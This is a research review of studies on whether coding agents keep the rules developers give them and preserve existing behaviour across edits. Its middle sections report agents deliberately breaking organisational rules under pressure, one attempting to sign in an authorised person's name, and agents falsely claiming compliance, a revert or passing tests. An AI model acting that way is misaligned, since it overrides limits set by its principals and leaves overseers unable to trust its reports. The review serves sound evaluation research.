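"Constraint decay" may occur because a service with a database is harder to build. This is a simpler explanation than the one the name suggests, that agents get worse as instructions accumulate. An agent can keep articles and users in ordinary variables unless the prompt requires a database. Then it has to design tables, create them when the server starts, connect to the database and write correct queries, and any of these steps can go wrong.

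To estimate the cost of each rule, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed only in that rule:

| Added rule | Average change in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | -19.3 points | 2.5 |
| SQLite | -14.3 points | 2.5 |
| Layered architecture | -9.1 points | 1.6 |
| SQLAlchemy (ORM for Python) | -1.5 points | 2.1 |
| Sequelize (ORM for Node.js) | -0.6 points | 2.2 |

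The database accounts for most of the decline. Wrong queries and crashes in database code made up 47% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors, and neither can happen in a program without a database. The agents also had more to do at L3, where they generated an average of about 26,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run, compared with 13,000 at L0.

The ORM rule is the best evidence against a general penalty for longer instructions. It is added to a database rule, so it changes how agents write queries but adds little work, and its measured effect is indistinguishable from zero. The architecture rule is harder to interpret because agents lost 9 points with it even though it adds no features. This may be because spreading a program over more files gives them more connections to get wrong. The loss comes from the rule, though not necessarily from stating it in the prompt.

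The choice of framework made a large difference too. Scores averaged over three models ranged from 51.4% with Express to 18.5% with Hono. Half of MiniMax's logic errors came from Fastify's default of rejecting certain requests with an empty body. A developer who requires a particular tool therefore also has to deal with any trouble the agent has using it.

A cleaner experiment would require at every level that the data survive a restart, and vary only whether the prompt names the database. Every agent would then need permanent storage, so a remaining drop would be harder to attribute to the extra work.

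Structural rules don't always make code fail more functional tests. The blog post *Can we force LLMs to generate the code we really want?* reports an experiment with the Singleton pattern, which allows a program to create only one object of a class. Given a simple instruction to use the pattern, Llama 3.3 followed it every time, and the share of functional tests it passed rose by 34 points. The best prompting strategy differed between models. The experiment required only one pattern, which is a much smaller demand than a database and four layers.

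For the ledger, these results are a reason to be careful about adding "use PostgreSQL" to a request to add a fee. They aren't evidence that adding "the balances must always add up to 700" would do similar harm, because Dente and colleagues never varied the description of behaviour.

### Edits to existing code

The CG², ContractEval and Singleton results, like those of Newcomb and of Guo and Huang, concern new code, as do the 80 tasks behind the 30-point decline. Dente and colleagues also ran 20 tasks on five existing repositories that implement the same web service. They removed one or more features, such as comments or user profiles, and asked the agent to restore them. The removed code ranged from 161 to 2,604 lines. The prompt contained the service's specification and one sentence of instructions, so the agent had to infer the layers, the database and the ORM from the remaining code.

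GPT-5.2 completed 50% of these tasks in one agent program and 55% in the other, while the other three models completed between 13% and 48%. A run had to pass the entire test suite, so an agent also failed if it broke a feature that still worked. Every combination of model and agent program that Dente and colleagues had also tested at L3 completed a larger share of these tasks than of the L3 tasks. Most of the service was already there, so this isn't a fair comparison of working on existing code with writing new code.

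The 20 tasks can't show whether stating the repository's rules helps, because no group of agents received them in writing. Qu and colleagues earlier tested agents on existing files, with and without a block stating what the user had authorised, but they measured whether agents overstepped their authority, not whether the edited program still behaved correctly.

None of these studies tests agents on the same edit to a working repository with and without behavioural invariants in the prompt. The effect could be smaller than for new code, because the agent can infer many invariants from the existing code and tests. It could be larger, because an invariant may depend on a file the agent never opens, such as the one with the account-closing function.

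Testing this would take many runs if the effect is as small as in CG². Suppose agents damage existing behaviour in 10% of edits and stating the invariants reduces this to 7%. An experimenter would need about 1,350 independent runs in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 300 runs in each arm, the rate would have to fall to about 4% to give the same chance of detection.

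## Whether agents keep the rules they are given

Coding agents break many of the rules that developers write for them. The same agent may follow one rule in every commit and ignore another every time. Some violations are lapses during a long session, while others are deliberate choices to break a rule in order to finish the task. The evidence again covers structural and process rules, not properties of the program's data such as the ledger's total.

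### Rules files and real commits

Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of rules files, along with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex made in 268 public repositories while those versions were in force. They wanted a script for each instruction that could decide whether a commit had followed it. Most of the text dropped out along the way:

| Stage | Instructions left |
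|---|---|
| Candidates a language model extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Stated directly | 10,324 |
| Also prescribe a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also leave a trace in the changed files | 6,552 |
| Have an accepted script | 4,123 |
| Have at least one commit to check | 2,053 |

"Run the linter" is a clear instruction, but the fourth stage excludes it because it leaves no such trace. Half of the 2,053 remaining instructions concern implementation details, and only 18 concern security.

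For each instruction, a small language model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the instruction and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and largely agreed with another script. One of the researchers read a sample of 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) did what the instruction required.

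On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed most instructions either always or never. They followed 54.4% of instructions in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some.

The measurement errors go in both directions. The most common fault in the scripts was to treat an example from the rules file as a literal requirement, so that correct code failed. But 62.3% of the accepted scripts report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant to check. Voria and colleagues skipped commits that touched no file of the right type, but a commit can touch such a file and still have nothing to do with the rule. The scripts also check whole files instead of the changed lines, so a violation that was already there can count against the agent. Voria and colleagues couldn't estimate the net effect of these errors. They also don't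 know what the agents would have done without the instruction, so some of the compliance may be default behavior.

### Why the average rate misleads

Small samples explain part of the split. Half of the instructions had three applicable commits or fewer, and the 540 with only one could only score 0% or 100%. But small samples can't explain the whole split. If agents kept every rule 60% of the time, independently in each commit, about 9% of rules with five commits would score 0% or 100%. Among the 819 instructions with five or more commits, 86.2% did. Faulty scripts may exaggerate the split, because a script that checks for the wrong thing will probably fail every commit.

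With a split this sharp, it is wrong to multiply the average across rules. For a file with ten rules, raising 0.598 to the tenth power gives about a 0.6% chance that an agent keeps all ten in a given commit. The true figure is close to 100% if all ten are rules that agents always keep, and 0% if even one is a rule they never keep. The product might still be right as an average over many files if the two types of rule were distributed among them at random, but it would be wrong for almost any single file.

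The same mistake is possible when estimating compliance over several commits. Multiplying the average compliance rate across five commits suggests about an 8% chance that agents will keep a given rule in all five. Yet for more than half of the rules, agents complied in every commit that the scripts checked. A developer would therefore learn more from checking each rule on a handful of commits than from any overall rate, because agents that have ignored a rule five times will probably ignore it again.

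The evidence for differences between groups of rules is weaker. Agents followed instructions about testing less often (49.2%) than those about implementation details (63.6%), and this is the only difference between categories that remained when Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with few commits. Agents followed architecture rules 38.2% of the time on average, but there were only 40 of these rules. Copilot's commits followed 66.0% of their instructions on average, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. These averages can't be used to rank the three agents, because they worked from different rules files in different repositories.

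### Three ways to break a rule

A commit doesn't show why an agent broke a rule. Suppose AGENTS.md says that the ledger module must not import outside libraries, and the agent imports one. The agent may have missed the rule, because the file never loaded or the rule had no influence when the agent wrote that line. It may have misread the rule, for example by taking "outside" to mean outside the company. Or it may have understood the rule and imported the library anyway because that made the task easier.

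A rule that the agent didn't notice needs a better place or a reminder, and a rule that it misread needs clearer wording. Neither fix does much when the agent overrides a rule, so that case needs an independent check. To tell the three cases apart, a researcher needs a record of what the agent read and wrote, or at least a rule so simple that misreading it is implausible.

### Fading over a session

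In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested a very simple rule that required Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions on two web projects, mostly with the model Sonnet 4.6. In the sessions without a rules file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so any comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule. The data from real repositories can't show whether a rule caused the agent's behavior.

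How often Sonnet 4.6 complied depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the comment | Odds ratio per further function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a status endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% | Too few functions |
| Add a button component | 1.2 | 84.4% | Too few functions |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | 1.005 (no detectable change) |
| Restructure a sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | 0.955 |
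| Add an analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3% | 0.831 |

Across all tasks, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6% with each additional function in a session (odds ratio 0.944). At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to 69% after ten more functions.

In the actual sessions, compliance dropped early, levelled off and then partly recovered. In sessions with at least one omission, the first came at a median of the fourth function the agent wrote. After that first omission, agents still added the comment to 55% of functions, so they hadn't permanently stopped following the rule. Most of the late recovery occurred because agents tended to write page and layout files late in the session and complied well in those throughout. In the component files of the analytics task, compliance fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in the middle of the session and 14%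 near the end.

McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs a separate replication. It did recur in the same direction on the second project and with the model Opus 4.6. Each session consisted of a single request, so the experiment didn't test long conversations in which the agent summarises earlier messages to save space.

Misreading probably didn't cause these omissions. Claude Code explicitly mentioned the rule in 112 of 1,150 sessions, so it had registered the rule at least in those sessions, yet 28% of the functions in them still lacked the comment. The agent followed the rule on and off, which looks more like lapses than a decision to drop it, but the data can't confirm this.

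The sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code, and compliance on it was 26 points lower than on the analytics page, which needed about as many functions. That is worrying for anyone who wants to protect a working program, but one task is not enough to show that editing caused the difference.

### Where the rule is written

McMillan varied the length of the rules file from 25 to 500 lines and found no detectable difference in compliance, which stayed between 60.0% and 67.7%, although developers often worry that rules get lost in long files. Adding a second file that prohibited the required comments inside function bodies also made no detectable difference, with compliance at 64.1% with the file and 63.7% without it. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect in both cases. The rule's position in the file and the number of files had no detectable effect either, but McMillan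 could only exclude differences larger than about six percentage points.

Whether the rule is in the rules file or somewhere else may matter more. In a pilot experiment for *Harness-IF*, researchers gave nine models pairs of contradictory style rules, with each rule in a different part of the agent's instructions, and then swapped the two. Rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent), the project's rules file and the user's request did equally well. They usually beat rules in tool descriptions, which explain what a tool does, and in skill descriptions, which explain how to do a certain kind of job. The user's request comes last in the text the model receives, so its tie with the system prompt and rules file is evidence against the idea that the latest instruction wins.

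This pilot used only four pairs of rules and older models, and the exact order appeared in just six of the nine models. It also measured only which rule models followed when two conflicted. In the main part of *Harness-IF*, models followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts, though the rules in the two places weren't the same. The pilot suggests that AGENTS.md is about as good a place for an invariant as the request itself, and that a skill description is a worse place if another instruction might contradict the invariant.

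The main part also measured how much of the models' apparent obedience was behavior they would have shown without the rules. The researchers identified rules that go against what models do by default, partly by running tasks with the rules left out. All 12 models did worse on these rules than overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, which did best, followed 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of those that opposed a default. Failures to take a required action made up 77.1% of all failures, mainly because most rules require an action. Per opportunity, models broke rules that forbid or cap something nearly as often as rules that require an action (20.8% compared with 23.8%).

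The exact compliance levels are uncertain. GPT-5.2 took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 cases where both gave a clear verdict. The gap between default and non-default rules is more trustworthy, because a 13-point gap also appeared where programs alone gave the verdict. If an agent would have kept the ledger's total constant anyway, its success on that rule is little evidence of how it treats a rule it wouldn't have followed without being told.

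### Rules that oppose a model's values

Some defaults come from what a model has learned to value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 with three pairs of opposing rules in an AGENTS.md file. In the first pair, one rule required the agent to pass on raw user records with `anonymize=False`, under an authorised data agreement, and the other required `anonymize=True`. The second pair set convenience against security by requiring or forbidding passwords in the source code. The third set speed against security by requiring the agent either to rely on a stored login or to check it again before sensitive operations.

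Each run had 12 requests in random order. The researchers tested each rule ten times in ordinary code and ten times in code with comments that argued against the rule. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that external auditors had found a critical privacy problem.

The models mostly drifted towards privacy and security. GPT-5 mini never broke the rule requiring it to pass on raw records when there were no hostile comments, but broke it almost every time when there were. Haiku also drifted considerably with hostile comments. When the rule required anonymity and the comments claimed that raw data was more useful, GPT-5 mini and Haiku almost always kept the rule, but Grok broke it and told the user that it was exporting the records without anonymising them. In the test of speed against security, every GPT-5 mini run was breaking the speed rule by the ninth request,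 while Haiku and Grok rarely broke it.

Saebo and colleagues detected violations by searching the code for fixed patterns, which doesn't show why the agent broke the rule. They therefore used another model to look for cases where the agent explicitly planned to break it. The two measures agreed closely in the speed test under pressure. When there were no hostile comments, they disagreed on the rule to write passwords into the code, so some of those violations may have been failures to carry out the rule rather than deliberate violations. The second measure can identify a deliberate violation only if the agent writes about it.

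An agent that finds a notice about auditors in the code also has some reason to think the rule is out of date. The mirror-image runs partly control for this, because they also had comments, which mostly didn't change the agents' behaviour. But a warning about large fines may simply be a better argument than a complaint about lost accuracy. Violation rates tended to rise over the 12 requests, but the agents were also reading more hostile comments as they went, so the rise isn't clean evidence of fading.

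The programs were small, and the researchers designed the rules to force a choice between two options. I doubt this cause matters much for a rule like "the balances must always add up to 700", which doesn't conflict with anything a model is likely to value. A model would be more likely to break a rule to log every customer's full name with each transfer for this reason.

### Rules that clash with the task

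Instructions can also conflict by accident. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a rules file that told them to add idempotency keys and to do exactly what the task asks. An idempotency key is an identifier that a program attaches to a request so that the server carries out a payment only once, even if the request arrives twice. The tasks didn't ask for the keys, so the two rules conflicted, which Dhuri hadn't intended.

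Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) followed the task rather than the rule. Codex CLI followed the rule, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete with all tests passing, although it passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests, which it could see, did pass.

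The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's view that the task should take priority. Tests that checked only for idempotency keys would have given Codex the best score. The 11 steps come from four small repositories, where each step builds on the one before, and Dhuri ran each combination once, so the result illustrates what such a conflict can do but not how often it happens. The ledger's frame condition, `modifies a, b`, similarly conflicts with the request for a fee.

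### Breaking a rule after reading it

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates such conflicts in 97 scenarios. Agents do office and technical work, not just coding, for seven invented organisations, and they can't complete any of the tasks without breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift. For example, a payment might need a second signature when nobody is available to sign. The agent can either do part of the work and report back or break the rule and finish.

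The researchers put the same rule either in an internal document or in the user's request. They also varied the pressure to finish. Under pressure, the instructions told the agent to see the task through, and an automatic message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Averaged over 12 open models, agents broke the rule in this share of runs:

| | Rule in a document | Rule in the request |
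|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| Pressure to finish | 43.6% | 8.5% |

When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so the averages may not apply to the agents most developers use.

An AGENTS.md file is probably closer to the right-hand column, because the agent loads it as an instruction and rules files tied with user requests in the *Harness-IF* pilot. A rule in a design document that the agent has to open is closer to the left-hand column. Developers who keep their invariants in such a document may benefit from copying the relevant ones into the request.

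Agents almost never broke a rule because they had not seen it. Under pressure, they broke document rules 1,016 times, and in 98.3% of these cases the rule had appeared in the agent's session before it first used one of the organisation's work tools. Another language model read a sample of the transcripts and found that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of 98 violations.

In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked a signature. It tried to sign in an authorised person's name, but the tool rejected the attempt. It then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting. After the second automatic message, it noted that the emergency option was only for payments that the bank had returned, but used it anyway. When the user's request contained the rule, the same model never made the payment, even after six messages.

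That is a clear override, but an agent can write down a rule and still misapply it. The judging model classified 178 violations under pressure, of rules in both documents and requests. In 83% of them, the agent gave the user's goal as a reason, and in 75% it weighed the conflict in writing, so overriding was common. But in 30% it argued that an exception applied, which could be a misreading or an excuse, and 37 violations happened during a test run or by mistake. Lee and colleagues can distinguish these cases because they recorded what appeared in the session, what the agent wrote and what it then did. Voria and colleagues had only the commits, and the main *Harness-IF* scores record only whether the agent kept each rule.

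### What the agent reports afterwards

The same 178 violations also show how often an agent's final report would alert the user:

| Final report | Violations |
|---|---|
| Claims that the agent kept the rule | 60 |
| Describes the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Admits the violation and justifies it | 43 |
| Admits the violation | 24 |
| Leaves the violation out | 2 |

Agents admitted the violation in 67 cases (38%). The 60 false claims and two omissions are clearly silent violations. The other 49 reports are less clear, because a reader who knows the rule could recognise the violation from the description. For example, Gemma's report on the grant payment included the payment method it had used and added that this was "as per the documentation".

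Lee and colleagues took the sample from tasks where the agent broke the rule only under pressure, with at most ten cases for each combination of model and rule position, so these shares don't apply to violations in general. The models that broke more rules also tended to admit it less often. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its ten.

Developers report similar failures in everyday work. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. They rated 326 of these high or critical in severity. The most common types were broken constraints, destructive operations and bypassed permissions. In 86 incidents, the agent claimed without evidence to have done something, and in 53 it produced false evidence, such as an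 invented test log. An incident can count under several types.

In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service, with the instruction "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." According to the developer, the agent changed an existing configuration file anyway, and the system no longer started. When the developer pointed this out, the agent claimed to have reverted the file and said that a comparison with the old version showed no changes, but the changes were still there. The agent had also added a library without checking that it worked on that platform, and the library crashed the service and forced an emergency rollback.

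The instruction in this case is a rather strict frame condition on the edit, since new code often needs a small change to existing code before anything uses it. It is unclear from the developer's account whether the agent overlooked the instruction, thought it didn't cover configuration files, or decided that the patch needed the change. The false claim about the revert is easier to judge, because the developer only had to look at the file.

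These incidents can't show how often agents break rules, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. The 3.3% obtained by dividing 547 by 16,586 is a share of GitHub issues, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Developers rarely file an issue when an agent does as it was told, and they are more likely to file one after serious damage, so the high share of severe cases isn't representative either. Over 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, which may only reflect how often people use agents for those tasks.

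Silent violations are probably underrepresented, because a developer has to discover one before reporting it. In another incident, an agent set up an oversized cloud database for a small development project without any warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30.

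## How often agents break behaviour that nobody restated

Researchers can measure how often agents break existing behaviour by rerunning a project's old tests after every edit. Incident reports can't show this rate. In five recent studies, agents mostly had to infer what to preserve from the code and any tests they could see. The share of edits that broke something ranged from 1–2% to nearly half. Differences in edit size, model strength and whether agents could run the old tests probably explain much of this range.

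### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces the largest of these benchmarks, BOBA-Bench, which is drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It has 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request corresponds to a change the developers made, and each chain rebuilds a stretch of the project's history. A language model wrote each specification from the tests that came with the change, and was instructed to describe only what those tests require. So a specification normally includes little about older behaviour, but the hidden tests cover it thoroughly. The median request has 2 tests for new behaviour and 45 for existing behaviour that must be preserved.

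The agent receives one specification in a fresh conversation, edits the repository, runs any tests it chooses and submits. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request starts a new conversation with the code as the previous request left it.

Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. They completed 51% of the chains on average, meaning that the final repository passed every hidden test:

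| Model | Chains completed | Completed with no failure on the way | Attempts in which a passing test broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
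| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The same agents complete about 95% of requests taken one at a time. At that rate, they would complete twenty in a row about 36% of the time (0.95^20), close to the 39% of attempts that finished without any failure. Cuadron and Gupta found that among chains with no failure so far, a roughly constant 3% to 6% failed at each request. So the low completion rates mostly reflect small risks adding up rather than agents getting worse as a project grows.

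The same applies to regressions. If they were spread evenly over the 20 requests, a 23% to 43% chance of a regression per attempt would be only 1.3% to 2.8% per request. A developer who sends an agent 20 requests a week would still get a regression every two to four weeks on average.

### What the agents broke

Going by test results, a chain's first failure was more often missing new behaviour than a regression. Depending on the model, the agent first failed to deliver the new behaviour in 49% to 62% of the chains with a failure, and first broke a passing test in 31% to 45%. In the rest, it did both at once. Regressions came first only when Cuadron and Gupta used a language model to sort the failures by cause. The model attributed 44% of first failures to broken existing behaviour and at most 11% to any other single mistake by the agent, such as wrong logic. These labels are rough. When two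 models labelled an earlier set of failures, they chose the same cause in only 55% of cases.

In 1,251 failures, an old test broke and the judge called the failure a regression. Of these, 1,111 broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, while 126 broke only tests from the original repository. So agents mostly damaged features they had built themselves, in conversations they could no longer see. They could run the original tests, but not the hidden ones from earlier requests. This doesn't prove that visible tests prevent damage, since many of the projects started small and had few original tests to break.

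In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to make some decorators (wrappers that add behaviour to a Python function) stackable. It searched the project's history for "prior compatibility expectations", found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". But that commit was its own work on request 8, and after the redesign two hidden tests from that request failed. The agent had looked for the right information, and a line or two in a rules file about how the decorators must behave might have supplied it.

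Invariants in a rules file would need maintenance, though. By the end of the chains, the developers had replaced the behaviour checked by 24.5% of the tests from earlier requests. BOBA-Bench stops requiring a test to pass once the developers' own code fails it, but an invariant in a rules file stays in force until somebody deletes it.

### Damage per edit

*TensorBench* found far more damage per edit. Its 199 tasks all extend one framework for numerical computing, and the framework's own randomised tests check whether the old operations still work. The benchmark reports the share of patches that broke an existing test only for the two Claude agents. For the others, one can calculate the share, or at least limits on it, from their failed runs:

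| Agent | Tasks on which it broke an existing test |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 | 16% |
| Claude 4.6 | 27% |
| Codex 5.3 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 45% |
| Codex 5.5 | 18% to 27% |
| Codex 5.4 | 27% to 40% |
| Qwen3 | 34% to 51% |

Every task description told the agents not to run the test suite, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The edits were also large and often touched code that many operations share. Claude 4.7's successful patches changed a median of 808 lines, compared with 73 for the developers' changes behind BOBA-Bench's requests.

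Small edits can also break existing behaviour. The October 2026 study *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* introduced SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The study tested two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each in five agent programs. In one of the two settings, every later task starts from the developers' code, which passes all the earlier tests, so if one of those tests fails afterwards, the agent's edit must have caused the failure.

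On average, agents in this setting solved the new task about 46% of the time, but solved it without breaking any earlier tests only 34% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the otherwise successful edits therefore broke something, even though the developers' own edits for the same tasks changed a median of only 17 lines. The short instructions may be one reason, since their median length was 24 words, compared with 493 in BOBA-Bench. The choice of models may also have contributed, as neither is its maker's strongest.

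*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a third benchmark, seems to contradict these results. It tested ten agents on 73 tasks covering four programming languages. In each task, the agent extended a single feature through 2 to 10 stages. Among runs whose final code passed the tests for the complete feature, only 3.3% failed the tests for older behaviour. Among runs that passed each stage's new tests at the time, 7.3% ended with the complete feature broken.

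Both figures exclude runs that had already gone wrong in some other way. Among all runs, 11.1% failed the tests for older behaviour. At BOBA-Bench's rate of 1.3% to 2.8% per request, a task with FeatureArc's average of 3.6 stages would have a 5% to 10% chance of a regression, so the two benchmarks' results are closer than they seem.

### Building on a mistake nobody noticed

An unnoticed mistake can also spoil the next edit. To measure this, Cuadron and Gupta separated the effect of who wrote the existing code from the effect of whether it works. They first had agents carry out the next request starting from either the developers' code or the agent's own code, both of which had passed the hidden tests. The agents did about 1 percentage point worse on their own code on average, and at most 3.6 points worse.

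Then they let agents continue from a request that had failed its hidden tests. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, not those it inherited, and the failure rate still rose by 18 points on average. Part of the increase has nothing to do with the broken code, because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. For three models, Cuadron and Gupta therefore ran the same requests again from the developers' code:

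| Next requests that failed | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After an undetected failure | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Same requests as in the row above, from the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. In that comparison, the undetected failure makes results worse by 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, though the estimate for Fable 5 is too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

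The SWE-Maintain study reached a similar conclusion by comparing agents' results on each later task when starting from the developers' code and when starting from their own earlier work. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was concentrated in code that already failed earlier tests, and agents did no measurably worse when the inherited code passed them all.

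68% of the inherited repositories failed an earlier test, and agents rarely fixed this. Only 1.9% of the tasks that started from such a repository ended with every test passing. The 68% includes requests that the agent never fulfilled, so it is not a regression rate. In 28% of these repositories, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

### Whether agents notice

In FeatureArc, the agent keeps the same conversation through all the stages, so it has a better chance of noticing an earlier error than in BOBA-Bench. It still failed to notice the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so detection was the bigger obstacle. Three language models judged from the transcripts whether the agent had noticed. Wang and colleagues checked 60 of these judgments blind and agreed with 56.

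In BOBA-Bench, agents ran at least one test before 97% of submissions, but a passing run barely predicted whether a submission would pass the hidden tests for the new request. After a passing run, 8.3% of submissions failed them, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. An agent that has misunderstood the request, or doesn't know about an old feature, is likely to write tests with the same error or omission.

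Agents also dismissed failing tests. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with a failing test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated or had existed before. An agent can check whether a failure existed before by running the same test on the code from before its edit, but agents had done so in only 23 of the 321 cases. Some of these dismissals may have been correct, since 45% of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour.

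A second agent isn't a dependable check either. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 1,090 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they were right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted nearly everything, including 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. They also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'.

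### Telling the agent that something broke

Telling the agent that it had failed helped more. Cuadron and Gupta repeated the chains, but after every failed request they sent the agent a very short message saying that verification had failed and let it try one repair. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with individual models gaining 1 to 22 points. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did when the code had been right from the start.

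The extra repairs also raised by 3 to 9 points the share of attempts in which a passing test broke, presumably because each repair is another edit, and here the agent makes it without knowing what is wrong. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of the requests they had missed when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test.

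These messages came from the hidden tests, which a developer doesn't have, but a developer who tries the program and sees a wrong balance can send the same message. The messages needn't always be right. In a smaller experiment with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points.

In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tried telling the agent which tests to run before anything had failed. Their tool reads a Python repository and uses file names, imports and function calls to work out which tests exercise which source files. It writes the result to a text file. After an edit, the agent looks up the files it has changed, runs the tests listed for them and fixes any failures. The file only lists where the old behaviour is tested, without describing that behaviour.

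The study compared three conditions on 100 GitHub issues, using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model compressed to run on consumer hardware. One condition instructed the agent to write tests before the code. Another combined this instruction with the list of tests at risk.

| Condition | Existing tests broken | Patches that broke at least one | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 6.08% (562 of 9,245) | 30.2% | 31% |
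| Test-first instructions | 9.94% (799 of 8,040) | 33.3% | 31% |
| Test-first instructions and tests at risk | 1.82% (155 of 8,536) | 33.3% | 29% |

Agents broke far fewer tests when they were told which tests were at risk than when they were only told to work test-first. The test-first instruction alone led to more broken tests than giving neither instruction. Naming the tests at risk did not change the share of patches that broke something, which was about a third in every condition.

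The two measures differ because a few patches failed every existing test. Under the default prompt, two such patches account for 402 of the 562 broken tests. With test-first instructions, four such patches account for 683 of the 799. Without these six patches, the counts would be 160 and 116, compared with 155 in the third condition.

A patch that fails every test has probably stopped the code from loading, which almost any test would reveal. So Alonso and colleagues have some evidence that the list prevents total breakage, but not that it prevents subtler errors, such as an edit that corrupts one balance while the program keeps running. With so few disastrous patches, even the effect on total breakage could be partly luck.

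### Tests that demand more than the request

Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. The developers' own code passes every hidden test in BOBA-Bench, so the tests can be satisfied, but a reader of the specification may not be able to tell what they require. A language model that re-examined doubtful cases by running the code classified 795 of 4,787 failures (17%) as caused by a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or contradicted it.

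This objection is weaker for regressions than for new features, because the starting code already passed the test and the agent only had to preserve the behaviour it checks. But the test may check a detail that no user would miss, such as the exact wording of an error message, in which case the regression is harmless.

FeatureArc's hidden tests look fairer. One of the researchers inspected 60 stages in which the agent's own tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, a specification stated the violated expectation outright, and in 12 it followed from the specifications. In the other 14, it followed only from the code in the starting repository, so those are the stages where writing down the old behaviour would have told the agent something new.

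None of the five studies tests whether a written invariant would have prevented the damage. The closest evidence is an experiment that Cuadron and Gupta ran twice, once with the tests from earlier requests visible in the repository and once with them hidden. The agents started from working code both times. For GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, the two models with clean runs in both versions, visible tests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points. These models failed only about 5% to 7% of the requests when the tests were hidden, so visible tests may have prevented most of those failures.

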